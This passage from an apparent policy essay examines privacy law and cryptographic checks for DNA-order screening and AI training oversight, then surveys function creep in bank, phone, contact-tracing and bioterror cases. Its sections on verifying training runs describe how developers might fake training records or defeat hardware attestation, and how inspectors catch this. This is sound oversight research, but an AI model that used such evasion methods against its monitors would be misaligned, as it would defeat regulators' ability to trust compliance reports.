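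Her objection to compelled decryption is more ambitious. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple would have had to write new software to do so, and it objected partly on free-speech grounds, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never settled the point. Since the 1990s several courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, at least when programmers use it to exchange ideas.

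Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption also expresses its public promise of privacy, so an order to build a backdoor would force the company to contradict itself. The government would have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks the government would fail, because a backdoor would open every customer's data in order to find the few who might be building something dangerous, who could encrypt their data themselves before uploading it.

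Lu's conclusion about the backdoor is more convincing than her argument for it. Other scholars she cites argue that code that only performs a function is not speech. The government often requires companies to build things, and a 1994 law, CALEA, requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police can tap calls. But that law does not make a phone company decrypt messages when it lacks the key, so Congress has at least once stopped short of what Lu fears. The size of the intrusion on customers seems a better argument against a backdoor than the provider's freedom of speech.

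### The Stored Communications Act

Congress can protect records that the Constitution does not. For example, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications and cloud companies may disclose about their customers. According to teaching slides from Stanford, the US government usually needs a subpoena to get basic details such as a name, address or login history, and a warrant to get the contents of stored communications.

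The draft cloud rule would have required providers to send the Commerce Department names, addresses and payment details without a subpoena. In a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), eleven trade groups pointed out that the Act bars these disclosures "absent legal process". They asked the department to explain how the rule was consistent with the Act. The signatories had a commercial interest in avoiding the rule, but their objection is serious. When Congress required platforms to report child-abuse images, it wrote an exception into the Act for those reports. It has written no exception for AI training runs, and a department cannot override a statute with a regulation.

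The department might have argued that customers consented through their terms of service, but that would have revived the dispute over whether a click counts as consent. The safer course is for Congress to create a narrow exception that lists the figures providers may report. A statute would answer the objection, which is mostly about who may authorise the reports, but the constitutional questions would remain.

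The Act's reach is also in dispute. In *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, Pell and Salgado (2024) complained that a state appeal court had removed much of the protection for the contents of users' messages. Stanford CIS argues that the Act requires a warrant for both a user's prompts to an AI model and the model's answers. The Act probably doesn't protect customers of DNA suppliers, because these companies sell molecules rather than computing or messaging services.

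CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* also question the department's authority. The draft relied on an emergency-powers law aimed at foreign dealings, but providers can learn which customers are foreign only by checking all of them, Americans included. The comments add that the same law bars the president from regulating the flow of information across borders. The first objection applies well to the identity checks, but the second applies better to services that deliver websites than to chip rental.

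### European limits on keeping records

American courts mostly start by asking whether officials carried out a search. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, by contrast, a duty to store personal data is an interference with privacy even if no official ever looks at the data. The interference needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that a milder measure would not do, and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion.

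The EU's Court of Justice worked out what this means for stored records mainly in cases about telephone and internet companies.

| Judgment | What the law required | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Phone and internet companies to keep data on everyone's communications and location for six months to two years | Struck down the EU directive |
| *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) | General retention under Swedish and British law | Ruled out general retention for fighting crime, but allowed targeted retention for serious crime |
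| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | General retention under French and Belgian law | Allowed it for a limited time when a state faces a serious and genuine threat to national security |
| *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) | Officials to keep air passengers' records for five years | Allowed retention after six months only for passengers whom objective evidence links to terrorism or serious crime |
| *SpaceNet* (2022) | German companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten | Ruled out general retention even for these short periods |

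The EU court objected above all to storing data on people with no connection to any crime. It also criticised the directive it struck down in 2014 for letting officials use the data without prior approval from a judge or independent body, and for setting retention periods without regard to how useful each kind of data was. The EU court's new judgments no longer bind Britain, but the European Convention on Human Rights still does. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) that governments may intercept communications in bulk if independent approval and other safeguards apply throughout.

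The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Because the regulation protects people rather than companies, it covers the name of the scientist who orders a gene but not the gene's value as a trade secret.

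CCIA warned that the American cloud rule would make it hard for providers to respect data minimisation in Europe. It gave no detailed legal argument, but EU law provides one. A company can cite a legal duty as its ground for processing personal data only if the duty comes from the EU or a member state, so a US order would not qualify. The company would need another ground, most likely its own legitimate interests, which it would have to weigh against the customer's.

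### Eight years of DNA orders under European law

Suppose the EU copied the eight-year minimum in NSTM-6 and applied it to every supplier's records. No European court has ruled on such a requirement, so the following analysis relies on analogy.

The rule would need a firm legal basis. NSTM-6 is an executive policy that a later administration can revise, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out. A European version would need a published law that clearly limits who may see the records.

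Its aim would hardly be in doubt, because a government has no weightier purpose than preventing mass death. It would also intrude less than the measures in the telecoms cases, where the court worried that phone records let officials draw precise conclusions about the private lives of almost the whole population. Few people order synthetic DNA, and a list of sequences reveals little about a scientist's friends, health or religion.

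The necessity test is harder to meet. The closest parallel is the ruling on air passengers, which also concerned records of every customer of a service, kept in case a few turned out to be dangerous. It suggests keeping records of harmless DNA orders for a short period and records of orders that a reviewer could not clear for a long one. Keeping all records for eight years would be hard to reconcile with that ruling.

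Investigators have a good argument for keeping records of DNA orders longer than six months. An attacker could order a virus in pieces that each look harmless, and nobody may notice the pattern until people fall ill. Deleting the records before then could destroy the only trail. Because DNA can be stored in a freezer for years, these records can remain useful much longer than passenger lists, which lose most of their value once the flight has landed safely.

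Other European rules suggest that a court might accept something between these positions. Banks must keep records of customer checks for five years after the relationship ends, and sometimes longer. Shops that sell certain chemicals usable in home-made explosives must keep records of those sales for only 18 months. The chemicals rule is the closer match in purpose, and it covers only sales of the listed chemicals.

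A European legislator who wanted suppliers to keep order records for eight years would therefore need evidence that old orders help to trace attacks, and a reason to keep every order's records for the same period. Courts would be more likely to uphold the rule if suppliers deleted customers' answers about their research soon after clearing an order, kept only the sequence and the buyer's identity for longer, and released those records to officials only with a judge's approval.

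## Checking orders and training runs without revealing them

Rules on stored records protect a scientist only while the people who hold the records obey the rules. Cryptographers are trying to design checks that create no readable records. In their designs, a screening service learns only whether an order contains part of a listed virus, and a regulator learns, without seeing the model, whether a training run broke a rule.

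Checks of this kind already work for DNA sequences, but for AI training they exist mostly as proposals and small prototypes. In both fields, people still have to decide what to check for.

### One answer and nothing else

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general aim. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples is a dog that sniffs luggage for explosives, so that a guard can learn that a bag is safe without seeing what the owner packed.

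Most checks reveal much more than they need to. A bar only has to know that a customer is old enough to drink, but a driving licence also shows her name and exact date of birth. She can't cut out the date and show only that, because nobody would trust the piece she cut out. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. They also describe a copy problem, in which people lose technical control over information once someone else has a copy. A trusted auditor can help with both problems, but the auditor then sees all the information and must be monitored too.

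They divide the solution into five parts, which fit the virologist's DNA order as follows:

- **Input privacy:** the screening service processes her sequence without being able to read it.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work backwards from the verdict to the rest of her design.
- **Input verification:** the service can confirm that the request comes from a genuine supplier.
- **Output verification:** the supplier can prove later that the check ran correctly.
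- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the rules of the check alone.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) warns that input and output privacy on their own can make it harder to tell whether information is accurate. For example, a dishonest supplier could submit a harmless sequence for an encrypted check and then make a different one. Preventing this requires linking the check to the machine that makes the DNA.

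Repeated yes-or-no answers can undermine output privacy, a risk that is easy to overlook because each answer seems to reveal little. Suppose a regulator may ask an AI company whether a training run used more than a certain amount of compute, and may choose a new amount each time. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so ten answers can narrow it about a thousandfold. The company would then have disclosed a trade secret without stating the figure. A private check must therefore limit both the number of questions and their content.

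### Comparing DNA sequences in encrypted form

If an outside screening service received the virologist's order in readable form, it would have a copy of her unpublished design. Suppliers could instead download the list of dangerous sequences and check orders themselves, but then every supplier would have the full list, including any new hazards that few people know about. SecureDNA, which a foundation of the same name launched in late 2022, is designed to avoid both disclosures.

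Hashing alone would not be enough to hide a DNA order. A hash is a number computed from a DNA fragment by a fixed public procedure, so anyone who obtained the hashed order could apply the same procedure to every published gene and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key and divides it among several organisations.

Let *h* be the hash of one fragment, *k* the secret key, and *r* a random number that the supplier's computer picks for this request. The check then takes four steps:

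1. The supplier sends *h*^*r* to the key holders. They don't know *r*, so the result looks random to them.
2. Each key holder applies its share of *k*. Their combined replies give *h*^(*rk*).
3. The supplier's computer removes *r*, which leaves *h*^*k*.
4. It sends this value to a database that contains *d*^*k* for the hash *d* of every listed fragment. If two values are equal, the fragments match.

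A small example shows why removing *r* works. Each party divides its results by 23 and keeps only the remainder. In this example, *h* = 4, *r* = 3, and two key holders have the shares 2 and 3, so *k* = 5. The supplier calculates 4^3 = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. The first key holder calculates 18^2 and returns the remainder, 2. The second calculates 18^3 and returns the remainder, 13. The supplier multiplies 2 by 13 to get 26, which leaves a remainder of 3.

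To cancel *r*, the supplier raises 3 to the fourth power and gets 81, which leaves 12 when divided by 23. This works because exponents in this small system repeat every 11 steps, so raising a number to the power *r* = 3 and then to the power 4 is the same as raising it to the power 12, which has the same effect as the power 1. Applying the whole key directly gives the same answer, since 4^5 = 1,024 also leaves 12. If the fragment is on the list, the database also contains 12.

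Anyone could find the secrets in this example by trial and error, but the real system uses numbers too large for this to be practical. It also splits the key among several holders using Shamir secret sharing. A minimum number of holders must take part, and a smaller group learns nothing about the key.

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The order, the verdict and any matches | The rest of the hazard list |
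| Each key holder | That a request has arrived | The sequence, or whether it matched |
| Database operator | Which listed entries a request matched | The harmless sequences in the order |
| Curator of the list | The readable list | The orders |

These protections depend on the parties staying independent. If enough key holders colluded with the database operator, they could transform any gene they chose and check whether a supplier had submitted it.

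Encryption also gives much more privacy to people who print DNA on a benchtop synthesiser than to customers of commercial suppliers. A supplier has to read the sequence it makes, so encryption hides its customers' designs only from the screening service. With a benchtop machine, the design need never leave the laboratory in readable form, which weakens the legal argument that compulsory checks on such machines intrude on the user's privacy.

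Ordinary screening software can look for sequences that resemble a known threat, but encrypted comparison finds only exact matches, because *h*^*k* and *d*^*k* are equal only if the two fragments are identical. SecureDNA's curators therefore add altered versions of dangerous sequences to the list and periodically change the selection. An encrypted system relies heavily on its curators' ability to predict which alterations matter.

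### SecureDNA's tests and its use

SecureDNA's developers tested it on 67 million base pairs (letters) of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made, equivalent to about 45,000 genes of the length the virologist ordered. They measured the system's speed and its specificity, meaning how reliably it lets harmless DNA through. Real orders are useful for measuring this because they include the odd sequences that customers buy. They are less useful for estimating how many attackers the system would miss, since ordinary orders presumably include few attacks or none.

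The system is free, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says it flags matches as short as 30 base pairs, well below NSTM-6's minimum of 50. Biologists can also run it before they order. Asimov's *SecureDNA Scanner* lets users of the company's DNA-design software run the check from a menu. Checking early might save an honest customer from a surprise flag, but the availability of this option doesn't show what share of the world's orders goes through the system.

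Outside computer scientists have also examined SecureDNA (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, 2025). They found a weakness in how its parts identified one another, which version 1.1.0 fixed, and concluded that a secure system needs more than sound cryptography.

SecureDNA's team told the reviewers that the system's security depends partly on watching for unusual behaviour, with automatic alerts and sometimes human intervention. The public description of the system does not mention this monitoring, and the reviewers did not see the code. Monitoring for misuse of the service seems sensible, but customers cannot judge how much it reveals about them unless the foundation describes it.

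Scientists who regularly work with dangerous sequences can avoid repeated refusals by getting an exemption token. A biosafety officer grants the token, and the supplier's system uses it to check that the customer may order a particular listed sequence. A virologist would have to explain herself once instead of with every order. But the token shows that she works with the sequence, and an amateur without a biosafety officer may have no way to get one.

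### Finding an order split among several suppliers

Companies could compare their sales records to catch an attacker who splits a dangerous order among them, but these records contain many names and trade secrets. The research questions in *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* include how suppliers or third parties could detect suspicious split orders.

S. 3741, the bill before the U.S. Senate, doesn't specify the cryptography for its shared mechanism to detect split orders, but a design like SecureDNA's could work. Every supplier would use the same key to turn any ordered fragment on the government's list into a coded tag, so the same fragment would produce the same tag at every supplier. Orders with no listed fragments would not enter the mechanism.

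The mechanism would then look for tags that together make up a large part of one listed gene. Comparing only the DNA would raise far too many false alarms. Suppose a gene has ten parts and 200 laboratories each order one part, chosen at random, every year. On average, 20 laboratories would order each part, so the mechanism would almost certainly find a complete set every year even if there were no attacker.

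The mechanism therefore also has to compare customers. Suppliers could turn each customer's verified identity into a coded tag, so that the mechanism could link purchases by the same unnamed person from several companies. An attacker with several accomplices would have several tags, which is a reason to compare delivery addresses and payment details too. Comparing more details would catch more attackers but also make customers easier to recognise. Only a few people may work on a rare virus, so colleagues could probably guess who had placed 12 orders for it.

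The bill also does not specify who learns of a match. The mechanism could alert only the suppliers involved, each of which already knows its own part of the order. One of them could then ask the customer for an explanation. Alternatively, the mechanism could send every match straight to the police, but that has the same drawback as reporting flagged orders that nobody has reviewed.

Coded tags could also ease the dispute over eight-year records. The mechanism has to keep records for years to link an old order to a new one, but it would only need to keep the virologist's tags, not her answers about her research. A thief who stole only the tags would learn much less than from her full file. European law would probably still treat the tags as personal data, because someone with the key can link them back to her.

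### Training records that a developer cannot secretly rewrite

Training an AI model adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers, in thousands of small steps. The rule being checked may concern the data, the amount of compute or a safety test during training, so an inspector has no short sequence to compare with a list.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early and detailed proposal for checking compliance with such rules. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep records that showed how its declared training runs had produced those weights. Inspectors would take a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the snapshots on them. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

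Inspectors can probably detect a large secret training run by checking a small random sample of a company's chips. Suppose a company secretly uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 10% chance of having taken part, so checking 44 chips gives inspectors about a 99% chance of finding at least one that did (1 − 0.9^44). If the run uses only 1,000 chips, they need to check about 460 for the same chance. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, and the calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the snapshots.

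A developer could also try to fake an acceptable training history after training a model. Commitments make this harder by having the developer regularly save the weights, the next batch of data and the settings during training, and give the inspector a hash of them. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing a single number would produce a different hash. If the inspector later asks for one part of the record, the developer has to produce the original.

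The inspector can then repeat that part of the training and check whether it produces the next saved weights. If the developer has falsified 50 of 1,000 segments in the record, repeating 60 randomly chosen segments gives the inspector about a 96% chance of finding a false one. This takes 6% of the original compute, or $6 million for a run that cost $100 million. If the developer falsified only one segment, the chance of finding it is 6%. Missing it could matter, because a short burst of training near the end can noticeably change how a model behaves.

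Repeating a training run may not give the same result, because chips can round numbers slightly differently. An inspector who accepts small differences gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that controlling the rounding can produce identical results on different types of Nvidia processor. They tested models such as GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

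*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that takes less computation. Language models briefly perform better on data they have just been trained on, so saved weights should do unusually well on the batch the developer says came immediately before. This makes a training record harder to fake without repeating the whole run. However, the inspector still has to use the weights, which are often what the developer most wants to protect.

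### Protected hardware and mathematical proofs

The inspector could run the check inside hardware that nobody can look into. When such a chip starts, it uses a secret key from the factory to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. This process, called attestation, lets someone confirm remotely that a genuine chip is running a particular program. Confidential computing keeps the program's data encrypted while it passes through the rest of the machine.

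To test a model, the AI company and the inspector would first agree on a program that takes the model's weights and the inspector's test questions and reports only the score. Each side would confirm the program's hash before supplying its secret. Neither would see the other's secret, so the company could not train its model to pass the inspector's questions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype they built and used to test versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

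How much this protection slows a chip down depends on the job. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that it slowed most typical requests to a language model by less than 7%. Training can slow down far more, because chips constantly exchange results and have to encrypt each message. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that each training step on four protected chips took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case. Nvidia says that its newer Blackwell chips encrypt the data they exchange at nearly full speed, which would greatly reduce the slowdown in training if it also holds for clusters of thousands of chips.

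Auditing a finished model is therefore much closer to practical use than privately verifying a whole training run. In 2024, Heim and colleagues still listed privacy-preserving verification protocols as an open problem for oversight through cloud companies.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to trust the chip. It shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two pens, identical except that one is red and the other green, have different colours. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to you again and asks whether he did. If the pens were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers should convince him that the colours differ, but he still won't know which pen is red.

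An AI developer could use the same idea to prove that a model with a certain hash was trained by a certain program on data with no banned documents. The proof would reveal neither the model nor the data. However, producing the proof takes far more computing than the training itself. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second.

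At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 has 671 billion weights, about 67,000 times as many. Proving that a finished model produced a particular answer is easier. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang did this in under 15 minutes for models with 13 billion weights. A regulator could use such proofs to check, at least for a small sample of answers, that customers are getting the model that passed a safety test.

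### Whether anyone can trust the hardware

Confidential computing was developed largely to protect a customer from outsiders, including the cloud company. When a regulator inspects an AI company that owns its data centre, the company itself has the motive to cheat, and its staff can open the machines. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access could defeat the protections of several widely used server processors. Guards, cameras and tamper-evident seals would help, but they would bring back some of the intrusion that the cryptography was meant to avoid.

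Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer, which creates the factory keys. Chinese and American officials would have little reason to rely on signatures from the other country's chips. In July 2025, for example, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips. The company denied building any.

Arms inspectors face a similar problem with nuclear warheads. The host country fears that the inspector's equipment will record the warhead's design, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged the equipment. Trask and colleagues note that researchers working on warhead verification have begun to borrow ideas from cryptography.

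In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues suggest layering several methods so that no single one has to be perfect. One layer would be security features in the chips, others would use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the rest would rely on people, for instance through whistleblower protection. A government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat every layer. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that many of these tools have yet to be built or thoroughly tested, and that the tools need safeguards against abuse of power.

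Encrypted DNA screening requires less trust in exotic hardware, so it could be easier to share across borders. ChinaTalk recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their AI talks and describes it as relatively easy to verify. A Chinese supplier is unlikely to send its customers' designs to an American service in readable form, but it might send encrypted fragments if organisations in both countries held shares of the key.

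### Who chooses what the check looks for

Trask and colleagues argue that the conflict between using data and protecting it is less fundamental than it often appears. SecureDNA supports this on one important point, because a supplier can check an order against a secret list without seeing the list or revealing the order. But Trask and colleagues also call such tools "morally agnostic" and ask whom an information flow is ideal for. A government could use the same mathematics to search private messages for banned political slogans without reading the messages that don't contain them.

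Under S. 3741, the commerce secretary would decide which sequences belong on the list after consulting other agencies, industry and academics. The public could suggest entries, and officials could add urgent ones provisionally, with help from software that scans the scientific literature. Provisional entries would allow a quick response when researchers discover a new threat, but they could also immediately hold up orders for a gene that turns out to be harmless. Outsiders also cannot easily challenge entries they aren't allowed to see.

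SecureDNA divides its key among several organisations, which protects the secrecy of orders, but it doesn't divide control of the system in the same way. According to Sherman and colleagues, the foundation generates the key, issues the top-level certificates and releases the software. Dividing the key also doesn't stop whoever controls the list from adding an unsuitable entry.

Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it proposed to compare photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage with a coded list of known images of child abuse. The cryptography would have prevented Apple from learning anything about an account until the account had a certain number of matches. Critics replied that a government could demand that Apple add other images, and that users could not read the list. Apple promised to include only images that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied,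 but it abandoned the plan in 2022.

DNA screening is less exposed to this danger, because a supplier learns which part of an order matched and may notice if a harmless gene keeps getting flagged. Apple's safeguard would still be useful, for example as a rule that two independent scientific bodies must approve each permanent entry. The government could also publish the length of the list and the reason for including each broad category without revealing the sequences.

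Encryption doesn't change the number of false positives, and it complicates the duty that NSTM-6 places on screeners to report flagged orders. A screener that cannot read the order may have little to report beyond the supplier and the matching entry. If officials respond by requiring screeners to collect customers' names, much of the benefit of encryption will be lost. Having suppliers file the reports instead would avoid this.

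Private checks may encourage more monitoring by removing a practical limit, the large staff needed to read a million orders. Comparing those orders with one more encrypted list takes almost no extra work, and officials can say that nobody's data will be exposed. A program approved to report only whether a training run exceeded a compute threshold could later be changed to report whether the data included certain books or political material. The developer would notice that the program's hash had changed, but might have no right to refuse the new version. A law could specify the permitted question, require a new vote to add another, and entitle the developer to examine a copy of the program before it runs.

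## Whether monitoring powers stay within their purpose

Critics often say that any monitoring power will spread beyond its purpose, a process known as function creep. Officials can add a question to an approved check, an entry to a list of sequences or a new user to a database. Four earlier cases give the critics some support, though the spread took a different form in each.

The cases are mainly useful for learning how monitoring powers spread beyond their original purpose and what stopped them. They can't show how often this happens, because people seldom write about the powers that didn't spread.

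### Bank reports on suspicious customers

Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers draw on a system that began with the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks verify their customers' identities and report large cash transactions. When a transaction looks suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The report names the customer and explains the bank's doubts, and the bank may not tell the customer about it.

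Congress expected the reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act to help trace the money behind crimes and the profits from them, according to *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981) by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Act also mentioned tax and regulatory investigations, and in 2001 the Patriot Act added intelligence work against terrorism. Congress made these choices openly, and the wording was so broad that officials could use the reports in many new ways without breaking any rule.

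The reporting also grew without any vote to expand it. The threshold for cash reports stayed at $10,000 for about half a century while prices rose more than sevenfold, so banks reported more and more ordinary transactions. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold could have the same effect.

By 2020, most federal and state law enforcement agencies could search FinCEN's database directly, according to RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020), which summarises a later audit. The auditors wanted FinCEN to encourage agencies without direct access to use the reports more. Auditors tend to see unused data as waste, so a review of whether a system works can lead to a recommendation that more people use it.

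Nobody has a good measure of the reports' benefit. In 1981 the auditors found that investigators made little use of the reports and that their potential value was unknown. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN still received little information on how the reports affected cases, because agencies largely did not collect it. This lack of information doesn't show that the reports are useless. Better figures could have settled part of the dispute described in American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, in which some bankers and members of Congress called the reports' benefits limited, while law enforcement agencies opposed any cut in reporting.

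The bank reporting system is the closest model for a duty on DNA suppliers or cloud companies to report customers. In all three cases, a private company that suspects a customer gives the name to the government. But bank reports interest many agencies because almost every crime for profit leaves a financial trail, whereas tax inspectors, for example, have no use for a gene sequence. Cloud records contain payments, owners and foreign connections, so more agencies would want them than would want gene sequences. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) predicted that customer records under the draft cloud rule would attract both government demands and hackers. The rule never took effect, so the prediction could not be tested, but the part about government demands fits what happened with banks.

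### American telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask a court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court accepted that almost all American phone records were relevant, because nobody could know in advance which ones would matter. The National Security Agency (NSA) then collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said, and kept the records for five years.

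The official purpose was still counterterrorism, but the records expanded from covering people with some link to an investigation to covering nearly everyone with a phone.

Analysts were supposed to start from a phone number with a suspected link to terrorism, but they could then follow its contacts out three steps. If everyone had 100 different contacts, a single search could reach a million people. In 2009 the NSA admitted to the court that it had been comparing new records with an alert list of about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the court's standard of suspicion.

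The public learned the details only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, then reviewed the programme with access to classified material. The Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014) reported that the board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, according to Threatpost. ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* notes that two of the board's five members disagreed with its conclusions.

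Defenders argued that the records could also reassure investigators that a foreign plot had no American contacts. That has some value, but investigators could have asked phone companies about particular numbers without storing everyone's call records.

Congress did roughly this in June 2015, when it ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies until the NSA requested particular ones. The smaller programme did little better. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, says it cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports between 2015 and 2019. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. One of those two led agents to vet a person and take no further action. The programme as a whole led to one significant investigation.

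Keeping every DNA order for eight years resembles the phone programme, because most of the records would concern innocent people and might never help anyone. But screening can stop a dangerous order before it ships, even if nobody ever opens the archive. The board's finding is a reason to doubt large claims about the usefulness of stored records, but it gives little evidence about whether screening works.

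### Singapore's contact-tracing app

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. The records stayed on the phone for 25 days, and health officials asked for them if the owner caught COVID-19. The government had told people the data was for contact tracing only.

In January 2021 Singapore's government disclosed that the police could also obtain data from TraceTogether, its COVID-19 contact-tracing programme. The police had not needed a new law, because they already had a general power to demand data. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, criticised the government in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (Singh, 2021) for failing to realise that this power applied to TraceTogether. He accepted that there had been no dishonesty or malice, according to South China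 Morning Post's *Coronavirus*.

The police had used the power once, to investigate a murder in May 2020. They got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021).

After a public outcry, parliament took up a new law within about a month. It allowed police to access the data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, rape and kidnapping, and ministers would have to return to parliament to add a category. An official who misused the data could face a fine of S$20,000 and two years in prison. In April 2022 the home affairs minister, Shanmugam (2022), said the police had not used the data for any investigation since that first request.

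This is the best outcome of the four cases, but the figure comes from the government itself, and the law kept a narrower form of an exception that people had not known about when they installed the app. The Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* defended the exception by arguing that completely denying the police this data would be against the public interest. A victim's family might well agree, but the same argument applies to almost any useful database.

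The app recorded whom ordinary people had been near, which neither DNA screening nor compute monitoring does, but the legal mistake could easily happen again. A law that requires suppliers to keep records for biosecurity does not prevent the police from demanding those records for another reason unless the law also limits existing police powers. The freedom of information exemption in S. 3741 would not limit those powers.

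### The artist and his bacteria

Steven Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, kept bacteria at home for his work. In May 2004 his wife died there of heart failure, and her death led to an investigation into whether he was a terrorist (Beebe and Herbeck, 2008, *UB art professor Steven Kurtz cleared of federal charges*). FBI agents and a terrorism task force searched the house. They took the bacteria, artworks and research for a project on the history of biological warfare (Triscott, 2008, *Steve Kurtz case dismissed*).

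Prosecutors charged Steve Kurtz with mail and wire fraud, but never with terrorism, over $256 worth of harmless bacteria that he had obtained through Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh. CAA News' *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008) says he had planned to use the bacteria in an educational exhibition about biotechnology.

Kurtz faced up to 20 years in prison. Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008) says the Patriot Act raised the maximum from five years, but Congress raised it in 2002 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a response to corporate accounting scandals. Ferrell was seriously ill and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour to avoid a long trial.

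Kurtz refused to make a deal. In April 2008 a federal judge dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face", meaning his alleged actions would not have been a crime even if proved. The government did not appeal, according to eipcp's *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (2008), a statement from his supporters.

In this case, a suspicion of terrorism that was never substantiated led to four years of proceedings about how one academic had supplied another. Prosecutors can reasonably say that they should not have to ignore a fraud they find while searching for a weapon, but these proceedings brought the public no measurable security benefit.

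No monitoring scheme led investigators to Kurtz, so his case is weak evidence about databases. It is more relevant to what happens after a screening system flags someone. Like a community biologist who orders DNA, he worked outside a conventional laboratory and had an unusual reason for wanting biological material. US guidance also calls for people to record transfers of sequences of concern, and each form gives investigators another statement they can later question. But a screening system might have helped Kurtz, because a record that an expert had checked and cleared the material would have been good evidence that it was harmless.

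### What makes a power spread

Kurtz's case did not involve a standing collection of records. The table compares the other three with the American rules on DNA and exported AI chips.

| Records | Who holds them | Minimum or usual retention | What the public knew or knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious bank transactions | FinCEN, in a searchable database, and the banks | Five years at the bank | The rules, but not which customers banks report |
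| American phone calls before 2015 | The NSA | Five years | Little until the leak in 2013 |
| Singapore contact data | The user's phone, until health officials requested it | 25 days | The health purpose, but not the police power |
| DNA orders under NSTM-6 | Suppliers, with flagged orders going to federal authorities | Eight years | The rules |
| Customers of data centres that import AI chips | Exporters and data centres, with some reports going to the Commerce Department | Five years | The rules |

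A central database makes it easy to put records to new uses. An agency that wants bank reports can search such a database by name, while one that wants DNA orders would have to approach every supplier. Screeners' reports to federal authorities could gradually grow into a central database, particularly if they include harmless matches.

When records are kept for a long time, a future official can search more of them, including those from years when the rules were different. Singapore's police could have obtained at most a few weeks of contacts from a phone, which limited the damage from the government's mistake before anyone noticed it.

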